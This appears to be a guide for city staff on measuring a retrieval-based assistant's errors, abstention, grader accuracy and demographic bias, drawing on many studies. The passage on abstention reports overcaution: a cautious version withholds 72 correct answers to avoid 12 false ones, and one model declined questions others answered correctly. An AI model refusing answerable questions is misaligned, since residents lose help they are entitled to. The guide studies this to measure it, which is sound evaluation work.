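Withholding half of the answers at random halves the share of all replies that are false, but the assistant becomes no better at recognising its mistakes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Multiplying the two gives the share of all replies that are false. Coverage is 91% for the current version, 45.5% for the version that withholds answers at random and 70% for the cautious version.

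The cautious version has the lowest risk, but it withholds 72 more correct answers to avoid 12 false ones. If a declined question counts as neither good nor harm, this version is better only if one false answer does more harm than six correct answers do good. That may be true for rent assistance deadlines but not for library opening hours, so staff could set a different level of caution for each topic.

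A single score implicitly sets how wrong answers weigh against declined ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract wrong answers from correct ones and divide by the number of questions, so one error cancels one correct answer. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth among the 36 models they tested. Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it counts a declined question as an error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives SimpleQA accuracies of 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for the older o4-mini, but o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, almost three times as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

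Recent models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer and how often they are wrong. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test with satellite images, GPT-6 Astra declined 58.5% of runs on one set of questions that needed a map and was right in 98% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol declined 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Across all runs, Sol was therefore right in about 72% and wrong in about 20%, while Astra was right in about 41% and wrong in fewer than 1%. Astra declined some questions unnecessarily. Of 25 questions that it declined in all three attempts, another model, Opus 5.5, answered 12 correctly every time.

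To compare two versions of an assistant fairly, Zhang and colleagues adjust one until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their error rates. The city could do this if its software scores how certain each answer is and withholds answers that score below a threshold.

Staff also need a written rule for what counts as declining. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), 20% of a model's replies counted as declined under one coding method and 1% under another. Mohammadi uses a sensible rule that a hedge does not cancel a claim, so "I'm not sure, but it is usually $60" counts as an answer. Mohammadi also scores each part of a question separately and distinguishes safety refusals from admissions that the material lacks an answer. Some faithfulness software needs adjusting to handle declined answers correctly. RAGAS, a widely used program, marked "I don't have that information"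 as an unsupported statement.

Finally, for each question the assistant declined, staff should check whether the passages in the prompt contained enough information to answer it. If they did, the assistant could have answered. Otherwise, it was right to decline, but the resident still didn't get an answer, and staff can use the first two questions of the procedure to find out why.

### Outdated and conflicting passages

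An outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 facts that had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They asked models about these facts first with no document, then with one that had once been correct. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but when given the outdated one, it no longer answered 74 of them correctly.

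Telling models to trust the document made this worse. In one experiment, outdated medical documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The instruction that worked well for Mohammadi, to answer only from the supplied material, could have a similar side effect. The city should probably keep it, since the model's memory of local fees is not a safe alternative, but keeping it makes accurate pages more important. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that small models told to decline when the evidence was unsound still failed if someone had replaced the correct detail in a passage with a plausible wrong one.

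Adding dates to passages only partly solves the problem. When Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old guidance and changed only the date of the question, the models' answers changed little. When the text also included an end date for the guidance, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in at least 47. The city's editors should therefore mark an old page with "this fee applied until May 31", because a publication date alone doesn't show whether the fee still applies.

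Search does not reliably prefer the newer version either. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a policy amended from 30 to 60 days has almost the same embedding similarity to a question before and after the change. It cites an earlier system that tracked document versions and raised accuracy on questions about them from 58% to 90%. Choosing the newest passage is not enough, because it may not answer the question. *FRESCO* (2026) tests rerankers on both recent but uninformative passages and informative but outdated ones.

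Passages can disagree for other reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the search results for 458 questions into five categories, shown here with examples from the city.

| Relationship between passages | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two pages give the same deadline | State it plainly |
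| Complementary information | One page prices residents' permits, another visitors' permits | Explain both |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Reports disagree on whether permits reduce traffic | Summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | A press release gives $60, the current page $75 | Give $75, and perhaps mention the old fee |
| Misinformation | A community website gives a wrong fee | Rely on the city's page |

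The tested models supported at least 90% of their factual sentences with the search results, but responded as expected to only 59% to 68% of questions. Questions involving conflicting opinions were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, responded as expected to 36% of them, rising to 88% when the prompt named the type of conflict. Newer models may do better, but a high faithfulness score would not show that they do, because an answer that presents $60 and $75 as equally current fees can cite a page for each.

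To test for this, city staff can put the old press release and the current fee page in the same prompt, ask the question 20 times with the passages in each order, and count how often the answer gives $75 as the current fee.

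## Turning an automatic grader's verdicts into an error rate

Staff can check 400 answers a week by hand, but an automatic grader can mark all 20,000. Suppose the city's grader flags 1,900 of them as false, or 9.5%. The true error rate is 6%, and the difference comes from the grader's own mistakes.

Two figures describe those mistakes. Sensitivity, usually called recall in studies of detectors, is the share of false answers that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. The table shows the week's results for a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

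| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Correct answers | 940 | 17,860 | 18,800 |
| All answers | 1,900 | 18,100 | 20,000 |

About half of the grader's flags are wrong, even though it rarely flags a correct answer, because correct answers outnumber false ones by almost 16 to 1.

If the provider updates the grader's model and specificity falls to 92%, wrong flags rise from 940 to 1,504 and the flagged share rises to 12.3%, even though the assistant has not changed.

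### The correction formula

If r is the true error rate, the flagged share is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

flagged share = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the city, the formula gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.75 = 6%. It also works for faithfulness, with unsupported answers in place of false ones.

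Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They show that an uncorrected score is too high when what is being counted is rare and too low when it is common. For the city's grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only at an error rate of 20%. Lee and colleagues count correct answers, while this section counts false ones, so their "sensitivity" is this section's specificity and their "specificity" is its sensitivity.

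The formula gives an accurate rate only if staff enter accurate figures. If the grader's specificity has fallen to 92% and they still use 95%, the corrected rate comes out at 9.8% instead of 6%.

### The margin of error

Staff estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader's verdicts with human marks, so both figures are uncertain. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

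variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share, n is the number of answers the grader marked, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and false answers in the human-marked sample. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add minor adjustments for small samples.

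Suppose the human-marked sample is 400 random answers, of which 24 are false. The corrected rate is then 6% plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. The 400 human marks alone would have given 6% plus or minus 2.3 points, so using the grader made the estimate less precise. About 80% of the corrected rate's variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. With a sensitivity of 80%, this grader would need a specificity of about 97.4% to do better than the human marks, however many answers it graded.

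Lee and colleagues found the same problem in data where people voted on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Human marks alone gave a more precise estimate than corrected verdicts from any of the seven graders they tested. On another benchmark, a grader using GPT-4.1 mini did well enough to be worth adding to the human marks.

The correction is more useful in weeks when nobody marks answers. If staff mark 1,600 answers in March, they can use the results to correct the grader's figure for each later week to within about 1.6 points, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Changes between weeks are easier to estimate than the rate, because any error in the estimated specificity cancels out. If the flagged share rises from 9.5% to 11%, the true rate has risen by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 points.

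Software can also find the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same point. The model recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones. The researchers drew new random samples of the papers and of both accuracy figures 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The city would resample whole conversations, because errors cluster within them.

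### Prediction-powered inference

When staff have marked some of this week's answers, they can use a different method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small human-marked sample with a model's verdicts on a much larger one. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight, λ, which depends on how informative the verdicts are:

rate = human rate + λ × (flagged share of unmarked answers − flagged share of marked answers)

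Suppose staff mark a random 400 of a week's 20,000 answers and find 28 false, or 7%. The grader flags 42 of the same 400 (10.5%) but 9.5% of the other 19,600. The marked sample therefore probably has a slightly higher share of false answers than the full week, so the estimate for the week should be lower than 7%.

The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 7 + (9.5 − 10.5) = 6%. If the grader flagged 22 of the 28 false answers, the best value of λ is about 0.5, which gives 6.5%. The margin of error is then 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the human marks alone, so 400 human marks with the grader are about as precise as 630 without it. With λ at 1, the margin would still be 2.5 points, no better than without the grader.

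*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to evaluate retrieval-based assistants, and it works in three stages. First, a language model writes questions and answers from the assistant's documents, including some deliberately bad answers. The developers then train three small graders on these examples to judge whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to those passages, and whether it addresses the question. Finally, the graders mark the assistant's real answers, and prediction-powered inference combines their verdicts with at least 150 human marks.

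In a test with real answers, ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers in one collection were faithful, when the true figure was 45.8%. On a second collection it estimated 83.5%, against a true figure of 85.9%. The grader's verdicts were right only 62.5% of the time on the first collection and 84.0% on the second. A grader can therefore help estimate an overall rate even when its verdict on a single answer is unreliable. But each estimate also used 200 human marks, which alone would have given an estimate within about 7 points of the truth on the first collection and 5 on the second.

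The graders in ARES are small by today's standards, and they worked poorly in languages other than the one they were trained on, so a city whose residents write in several languages would need people to mark answers in each one.

### When human marks are too few or too old

Saad-Falcon and colleagues settled on a minimum of 150 marks after testing with simulated assistants that failed 10% to 30% of the time. At the city's 6% error rate, 150 random answers would contain about nine false ones. If the grader caught seven of those nine, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 45% to 94%.

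With few human labels, the correction can produce impossible error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checked whether recommended products were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The share of items the grader misjudged ranged from 2.3% in one catalogue to 21.8% in another. Similarly, a specificity measured mostly on parking questions may be wrong for questions about rent assistance.

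Staff can estimate the error rate more precisely from 400 marked answers if they sample flagged and passed answers separately. Suppose they find 100 false answers among 200 that the grader flagged and 3 among 200 that it passed. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an error rate of 9.5% × 50% + 90.5% × 1.5% = 6.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. A random sample of 400 from all traffic would have a margin of 2.3 points.

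Old marks affect the two methods differently. Suppose staff marked their sample in March, when the error rate was 6%, and the rate has since doubled to 12%. If the grader has not changed, it now flags 14% of answers. The correction formula still gives the right result, (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 12%. Prediction-powered inference gives 10.5% with λ at 1 and about 8.3% with λ at 0.5, because it assumes March's marks represent the current week. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations.

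The correction formula fails if the grader makes different mistakes on the new answers, as it may when the assistant gets a new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++, which used separate human marks for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

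Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, separately for each model. This figure is 0.75 for the city's grader and zero for a grader that flags answers at random. It was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When it is that low, dividing by it magnifies small errors, so the city should mark more answers by hand.

### Long answers and related models

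Graders that choose the better of two answers often prefer the longer one. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, re-examined systems that retrieve information from a graph of linked facts. One of these, LightRAG, had beaten ordinary passage retrieval in 72% of comparisons. When they matched the lengths of the answers, showed each pair in both orders and repeated the grading, ordinary retrieval came out slightly ahead. Swapping the order could also shift the win rate by more than 30 percentage points when the grader compared two sets of LightRAG's own answers.

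*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its graders favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. On three datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), graders became less accurate as answers got longer, but on another dataset some became more accurate. The city can't assume a standard adjustment for length, so staff should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers.

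Scoring against a checklist can also reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to include each point. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1's raw score was 64.2 and GPT-5's was 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were about 45% longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

Many graders also favor answers from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared graders' marks with those of humans and unrelated graders, and found that graders favored related models in most of the pairs it tested.

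This preference seems to matter much less when the grader checks an answer against passages. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) changed one fact in the passages for each of 275 questions, for example turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into a 35% rise. GPT, Grok and Gemini models answered from the altered passages, then all three graded every answer against the original passages. Each model caught the inserted errors in its own answers almost exactly as often as the other two models did, with a difference of 0.5 points and an interval from −2.7 to +1.7.

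The city can therefore use the same model family to write answers and check their faithfulness, as long as it has measured the grader's mistakes. When choosing between two assistants, it should use a grader unrelated to either.

### Errors that graders miss

Answers that give two versions of a fact are especially hard to grade. Selvam and Ghosh's graders caught 85% of the answers that gave only the altered fact, but only 67% of those that gave both the original and the altered version. A grader could also miss the error when an assistant gives the permit fee as $75 in one sentence and $60 in another.

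*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a grader monitoring a live transaction assistant detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a grader flags nothing and its sensitivity is unknown, the true error rate could be almost anything. The paper also warns against using the one-fifth figure in the correction formula, because that figure is a share of failure patterns, while the error rate is a share of individual replies. The city has the same problem if it measures sensitivity on claims but reports an error rate for whole answers.

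Other graders flag too many answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested its grader on summaries that detectors had disagreed about. The grader flagged 81% of the summaries annotators had marked as faulty and passed 87% of those marked as consistent. At a true error rate of 6%, a grader with these rates would flag about 17% of answers, and 72% of its flags would be wrong. It would probably do better on ordinary answers, which are easier to judge.

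The graders that Mulakkayala and colleagues used to test repairs were far worse. Of the answers in which annotators had found no fault, the Qwen grader passed only 25.6% and the Llama grader only 21.6%. However, a detector had already flagged all of these answers, and RAGTruth's annotators are known to have missed many faults, so the graders' true specificity was probably higher.

### When people disagree

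These calculations treat human marks as correct, but people make mistakes and interpret instructions differently. Suppose two members of staff mark the same 400 answers. Each flags 24, but only 12 answers are flagged by both. They still agree on 376 answers, or 94%, mainly because most answers are obviously fine.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

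Two people who each flagged 6% of answers at random would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Staff should publish both kappa and the raw counts, because the 94% agreement rate alone doesn't show that each person confirmed only half of the other's flags.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human markers with GPT-4o on whether cited passages supported an answer's sentences fully, partly or not at all. The humans and GPT-4o agreed on 56% of 6,742 judgements. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases, while the human markers found none in 35%. A second person then marked 537 cases independently and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the first human markers (0.07). Both kappas are low, so this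 is stronger evidence that the task is difficult than that GPT-4o was right.

For another set of questions, the human markers could see GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different questions may explain part of the rise, but seeing the verdicts probably also influenced the markers. The city should hide the grader's verdicts until staff have finished marking.

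Human mistakes can make a good grader seem less accurate than it is. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false alarms. Most were real errors other than the one they had inserted. The city should therefore have a third person review answers where the grader and staff disagree. That person should also review a random selection where they agree, because correcting only the disagreements would make the grader look better than it is.

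### Freezing, rechecking and replacing a grader

A grader needs the same version control as the assistant it checks.

1. **Write the instructions.** Staff test and improve them on one set of human-marked answers, then measure the grader on another. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for both makes confidence intervals too narrow.
2. **Freeze the set-up.** Staff record the exact model version, instructions, settings and method of splitting answers into claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) fixes its grader's model, temperature and random seed, and checks a sample with a model from another company.
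3. **Measure its mistakes.** Staff mark a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts and publish the counts behind sensitivity and specificity.
4. **Rerun it every week on the same marked answers.** A lasting change in its verdicts must come from the grader, because the answers have not changed.
5. **Mark new answers every month.** Staff also do this whenever the assistant gets a new model or prompt, or residents start asking about a new topic.

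The weekly rerun can detect the drop in specificity from 95% to 92%. Suppose the fixed set contains 376 correct answers, and the grader originally flagged 19 of them. This week it flags 14 that it used to pass and passes 3 that it used to flag, so it now flags 30. If the grader were only varying at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur about one time in 80. Staff should then measure the grader's specificity again before they report any rise in the assistant's errors.

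Rerunning the grader on old answers doesn't test whether it judges new ones correctly. It may give the same verdicts as before on answers to March's parking questions and still misjudge half of the answers about a new housing benefit, which only the monthly marking would reveal.

The city will eventually have to replace its grader because providers withdraw old models. Fiedler points out that staff can measure a new grader by running it on answers that people have already marked, as long as those answers still resemble the assistant's current ones. Both graders should then mark the same few weeks of live answers. A new grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91% would flag 14.2% of answers where the old one flagged 9.5%, but both corrected rates would be 6%. If the corrected rates differ by more than their margins of error allow, staff should find out why before they retire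 the old grader.

Staff should also run the new grader on earlier answers still in the log, and mark the date of the change on any chart. OpenAI similarly lists earlier models' scores beside the new ones in its GPT-5.6 card, and warns that scores published elsewhere are generally not comparable because its graders, policies and datasets change.

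## Testing for demographic bias

An overall error rate can hide poor service to a small group. Suppose 5% of the city's questions are in Spanish. If 20% of the answers to those questions are false, compared with 5.3% of the rest, the overall rate is still 6%.

Staff can look for a group gap like this in two ways. They can send the assistant matched pairs of questions that differ only in a sign of someone's group, and compare the answers. This shows whether the sign itself changes its answers, but only on questions that staff thought to write. They can also compare the answers that real groups of residents receive. This shows which groups get worse answers but not why, because different groups may ask about different things.

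Social scientists used matched pairs long before chatbots existed. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with thousands of fictitious applications. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha.

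### Running a matched pair

1. Staff write a question and change only the sign of the group, such as a name, a stated identity or the dialect. One version might be "I'm Emily and I'm behind on my rent. What help can I get?" and the other the same message from Lakisha. For a dialect pair, a speaker of the dialect should write the second version, and another speaker should check that the meaning is the same.
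2. They list what a good answer to each version would contain. Here the two lists are identical.
3. They compare the passages that the assistant retrieved for each version. If the rewriting step drops the name, the search should return the same passages for both.
4. They compare the answers against the lists and note false claims, refusals and stereotyped remarks. The people marking the answers should not know which version produced them.
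5. They repeat each version several times, in a new conversation each time, to measure ordinary variation.
6. They count only the differences that exceed it.

Suppose the assistant mentions the city's emergency rent fund in 90% of its answers to Emily and 70% of its answers to Lakisha. If staff ran each version once, the two answers would disagree on this point 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). However, two answers to Emily would disagree 18% of the time and two answers to Lakisha 42% of the time, an average of 30%. The change of name adds only 4 percentage points, which is the square of the difference between the two rates:

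extra disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)² = (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04

Counting the pairs that disagree is therefore a poor way to measure bias. Most of the 34% is ordinary variation, and the extra 4 points make a large gap look small. Staff should compare the two rates directly, which also shows who received worse answers.

They also need many questions. Suppose they write 100 pairs, run each version ten times, and find that the answers to Lakisha include the required facts 4 percentage points less often on average. If the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is 1.96 × 15 ÷ √100 = 2.9 points. The 4-point difference is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to ordinary variation.

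The names may still differ in other ways. Eloundou and colleagues point out that language models also associate first names with age and religion, to varying extents. Staff should use several names for each group and add a control that swaps two names from the same group. If changing Emily to Sarah affects the answers as much as changing Emily to Lakisha does, the test has not found racial bias.

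### Identity words and the search

The retriever needs a different control. Repeating a search on an unchanged index usually returns the same passages, so ordinary variation may be zero. But adding almost any word to a question changes its embedding, which may change the passages whether the word is "Asian" or "tall". Staff should therefore compare the changes caused by identity words with those caused by neutral words.

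Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how identity words affect a search and the answer that follows. They added each of 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 short texts, which gave 2,100 pairs. Three small models classified each text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, using four passages from a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

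The identity term changed the number of toxic comments among the four passages in 599 pairs (28.52%). It changed the final classification in 18% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B. Oliveira and colleagues report no control with neutral words or repeated runs, so some of these changes might have happened without any identity term.

Terms for race accounted for 47% of the changes in retrieval, which the researchers interpret as evidence that race has the strongest effect. That share also depends on how many of the 21 terms concern race. If ten do, they would account for 48% of the changes even if every term had the same effect.

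The researchers also propose a Retriever Robustness Score. It adds the average embedding distance between the two sets of passages to the share of passages whose toxicity label differs. A score of zero means nothing changed, and a score above 1.31 is supposed to indicate a high risk of bias. The 28.52% figure counts any change in the number of toxic comments, regardless of this threshold.

The threshold is the 75th percentile of the study's own scores, so about a quarter of the pairs exceed it. Testers would get the same result with any other retriever if they set its threshold this way. Oliveira and colleagues also describe 1.31 as the upper quartile for pairs whose classification stayed the same, and give 0.97 as the lower quartile for pairs whose classification changed. On those figures, the threshold would flag a quarter of the first group and miss at least a quarter of the second.

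Even a better threshold could not separate bias from a change in results that the question calls for. When a resident adds "I'm disabled" to a question about permit fees, the search should find the page about the exemption, which may be far from the passages retrieved for the original question. Staff should instead use recall at k to check whether the search retrieved the passages needed to answer each version. If the page about the rent fund ranks second for Emily and ninth for Lakisha, and the prompt has room for five passages, retrieval has failed for Lakisha's version.

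Staff can find out how much each stage contributes by swapping the passages. They send the model Emily's question with the passages from Lakisha's search, then Lakisha's question with the passages from Emily's search. The table shows how often the answers might then mention the rent fund.

| Question sent to the model | Passages from Emily's search | Passages from Lakisha's search |
|---|---|---|
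| Emily's | 90% | 72% |
| Lakisha's | 88% | 70% |

Changing the passages lowers the rate by 18 points, while changing the name in the question lowers it by only 2, so staff should start with the retriever.

### Bias with and without retrieval

A model can be biased without retrieval, and retrieved passages can reduce or increase that bias. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 1,000 stereotyped sentences and asked whether they agreed with each one. They ran the test without passages, then with passages retrieved from web pages or Wikipedia by either keyword search or an embedding-based retriever. The table gives the share of stereotypes each model agreed with.

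| Model | No retrieval | Web, keyword | Web, embedding | Wikipedia, keyword | Wikipedia, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
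| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Retrieval increased agreement in 11 of the 12 tests of the first three models and reduced it in all 16 tests of the other four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. The results for the three Llama models fit that explanation, although most of the improvements for Llama 3 70B are small enough to be due to chance.

They also conclude that the choice of retriever has relatively little effect, which is roughly true for the larger models but not for the smallest. With Wikipedia as the source, Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 16.7% of the stereotypes after a keyword search and 43.1% after an embedding search.

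These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. Agreement with stereotypes is also a narrow measure, since a model could reject all 1,000 sentences and still give some residents the wrong deadline. The study is more useful as a design the city can copy by running its own matched pairs with and without passages.

Removing offensive material from the collection may not be enough to prevent bias. Hu and others found that retrieval can weaken a model's safeguards even when the passages appear unbiased, according to a summary of their work by Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

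Zhang and colleagues tested a related remedy, in which each model screened its own passages and discarded biased ones unless they were essential to the answer. With web pages and embedding search, this reduced Llama 3 8B's agreement from 25.0% to 4.2%, which is below its rate without retrieval. Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 39.6% to 42.6%. This shows that an assistant can become more biased after a developer adds a filter, but it doesn't prove that clean passages cause bias, because Mistral may have been poor at recognising biased ones.

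A collection can also favour one group without containing anything offensive. Zhao and colleagues asked questions with two equally suitable answers, such as a man and a woman who both had the stated occupation. They then controlled which group the passage at each position favoured, and found that a weighted sum usually predicted the bias of the answers:

output bias ≈ w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

Eₚ measures how strongly the passages at position p favour one group across all questions, and wₚ is the model's sensitivity to that position. The formula predicted the results of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings, which covered four models and both gender and political bias. The weights differed between models, and each position mattered less when there were more passages. Some weights were negative, so a passage favouring women in those positions made the model slightly more likely to choose the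 man. The city should therefore rerun its matched pairs whenever it changes the model or the number of passages, even if the documents stay the same.

### OpenAI's name-swap tests

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI could replay real conversations under different names. They replayed only the first message, because later messages would no longer fit if the first answer changed. The study covered six models, 66 common tasks and millions of conversations. A language model compared the answers for male and female names, and for names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

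One request asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between names disappeared. A result from a single wording may not hold for others, so the city should test each question in several forms.

To allow for ordinary variation, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the pairs that reversed a stereotype from the pairs that fitted it:

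net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose the model suggests nursing half the time and medicine half the time, whatever the user's name. Mary will get nursing and John medicine in 25% of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another 25%, so the net rate is zero, as it should be.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on randomly chosen English requests. It was higher for some tasks, especially writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly between groups. The city should likewise report its results by topic, because an average dominated by parking questions could hide a large gap on rent assistance.

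The grader's verdicts matched human judgements closely for gender stereotypes but less closely for racial ones, so the generally lower scores for racial stereotypes are less certain. Name swaps also miss any bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, because every version uses the same message.

OpenAI's later system cards cover less. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported results on BBQ, a benchmark in which some questions have no correct answer and others come with text that contains the answer. gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3 on the first kind and slightly worse on the second. Answering the second kind is closer to what a retrieval-based assistant does.

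OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also include the name-swap test. In the GPT-5.6 test, the user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley and then makes one of more than 600 requests. GPT-4o grades the harmful differences between answers to male and female names. OpenAI chose requests that had produced high bias in GPT-4o mini and were about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

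Dividing by ten is a rough adjustment, because the ratio between difficult and ordinary requests may differ for a newer model. Requests that exposed GPT-4o mini's stereotypes may also not expose new ones. The test compares only male and female names and measures stereotypes, so the city could not learn from a good score whether Black residents get accurate answers about rent assistance.

### Comparing real groups without demographic data

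Testers can compare the answers that real residents receive instead of inventing questions, but the city rarely knows who is asking. Most residents have no reason to mention their race, age or disability when they ask about a parking permit. Those who do mention these details tend to have more complicated questions, so the assistant's error rate on their questions may not represent its error rate for their group.

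The city could add an optional survey, but people who answer surveys may use the assistant differently from those who don't. It could also invite disabled residents, for example, to ask the assistant their own questions. This could reveal faults that staff would not have thought to test for, but it would not give an error rate for all disabled residents.

Another option is to infer each person's group from a name or neighbourhood. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that names do not reliably reveal demographic attributes, and cite a survey in which 19% of job applicants had altered their names over concerns about discrimination. Inference also creates a sensitive record about people who never agreed to provide that information.

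Mistakes in the inferred labels usually make a gap look smaller:

observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of people labelled as group members who are members, and b is the share of people labelled as non-members who are not. Suppose a group sends 1,000 of the week's 20,000 questions and gets false answers 12% of the time, while everyone else gets them 5% of the time. Software correctly labels 80% of the group's questions and 95% of the others. It therefore labels 1,750 questions as coming from the group, but only 800 of them do. So a is 45.7% and b is 98.9%, and the true gap of 7 points is measured as 3.1 points.

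Staff can correct for this only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the answers, and they may not be. Software that infers ethnicity from names might mostly identify recent immigrants, who may also be more likely to write in a second language. Staff would then measure the gap mostly for recent immigrants. Before relying on inferred labels, staff should check them against a sample of residents who volunteered the information.

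Language is much easier to observe because it is in the message. It is an imperfect sign of ethnicity or nationality, since many bilingual residents write in English. But it also matters in its own right, because a resident who asks in Spanish should get as good an answer as one who asks in English.

Even when the labels are accurate, staff need to account for what each group asks about. In this example, the assistant's error rate on any given topic is the same in both languages.

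| Language | Share of questions about rent assistance | Errors on rent assistance | Errors on other topics | Overall error rate |
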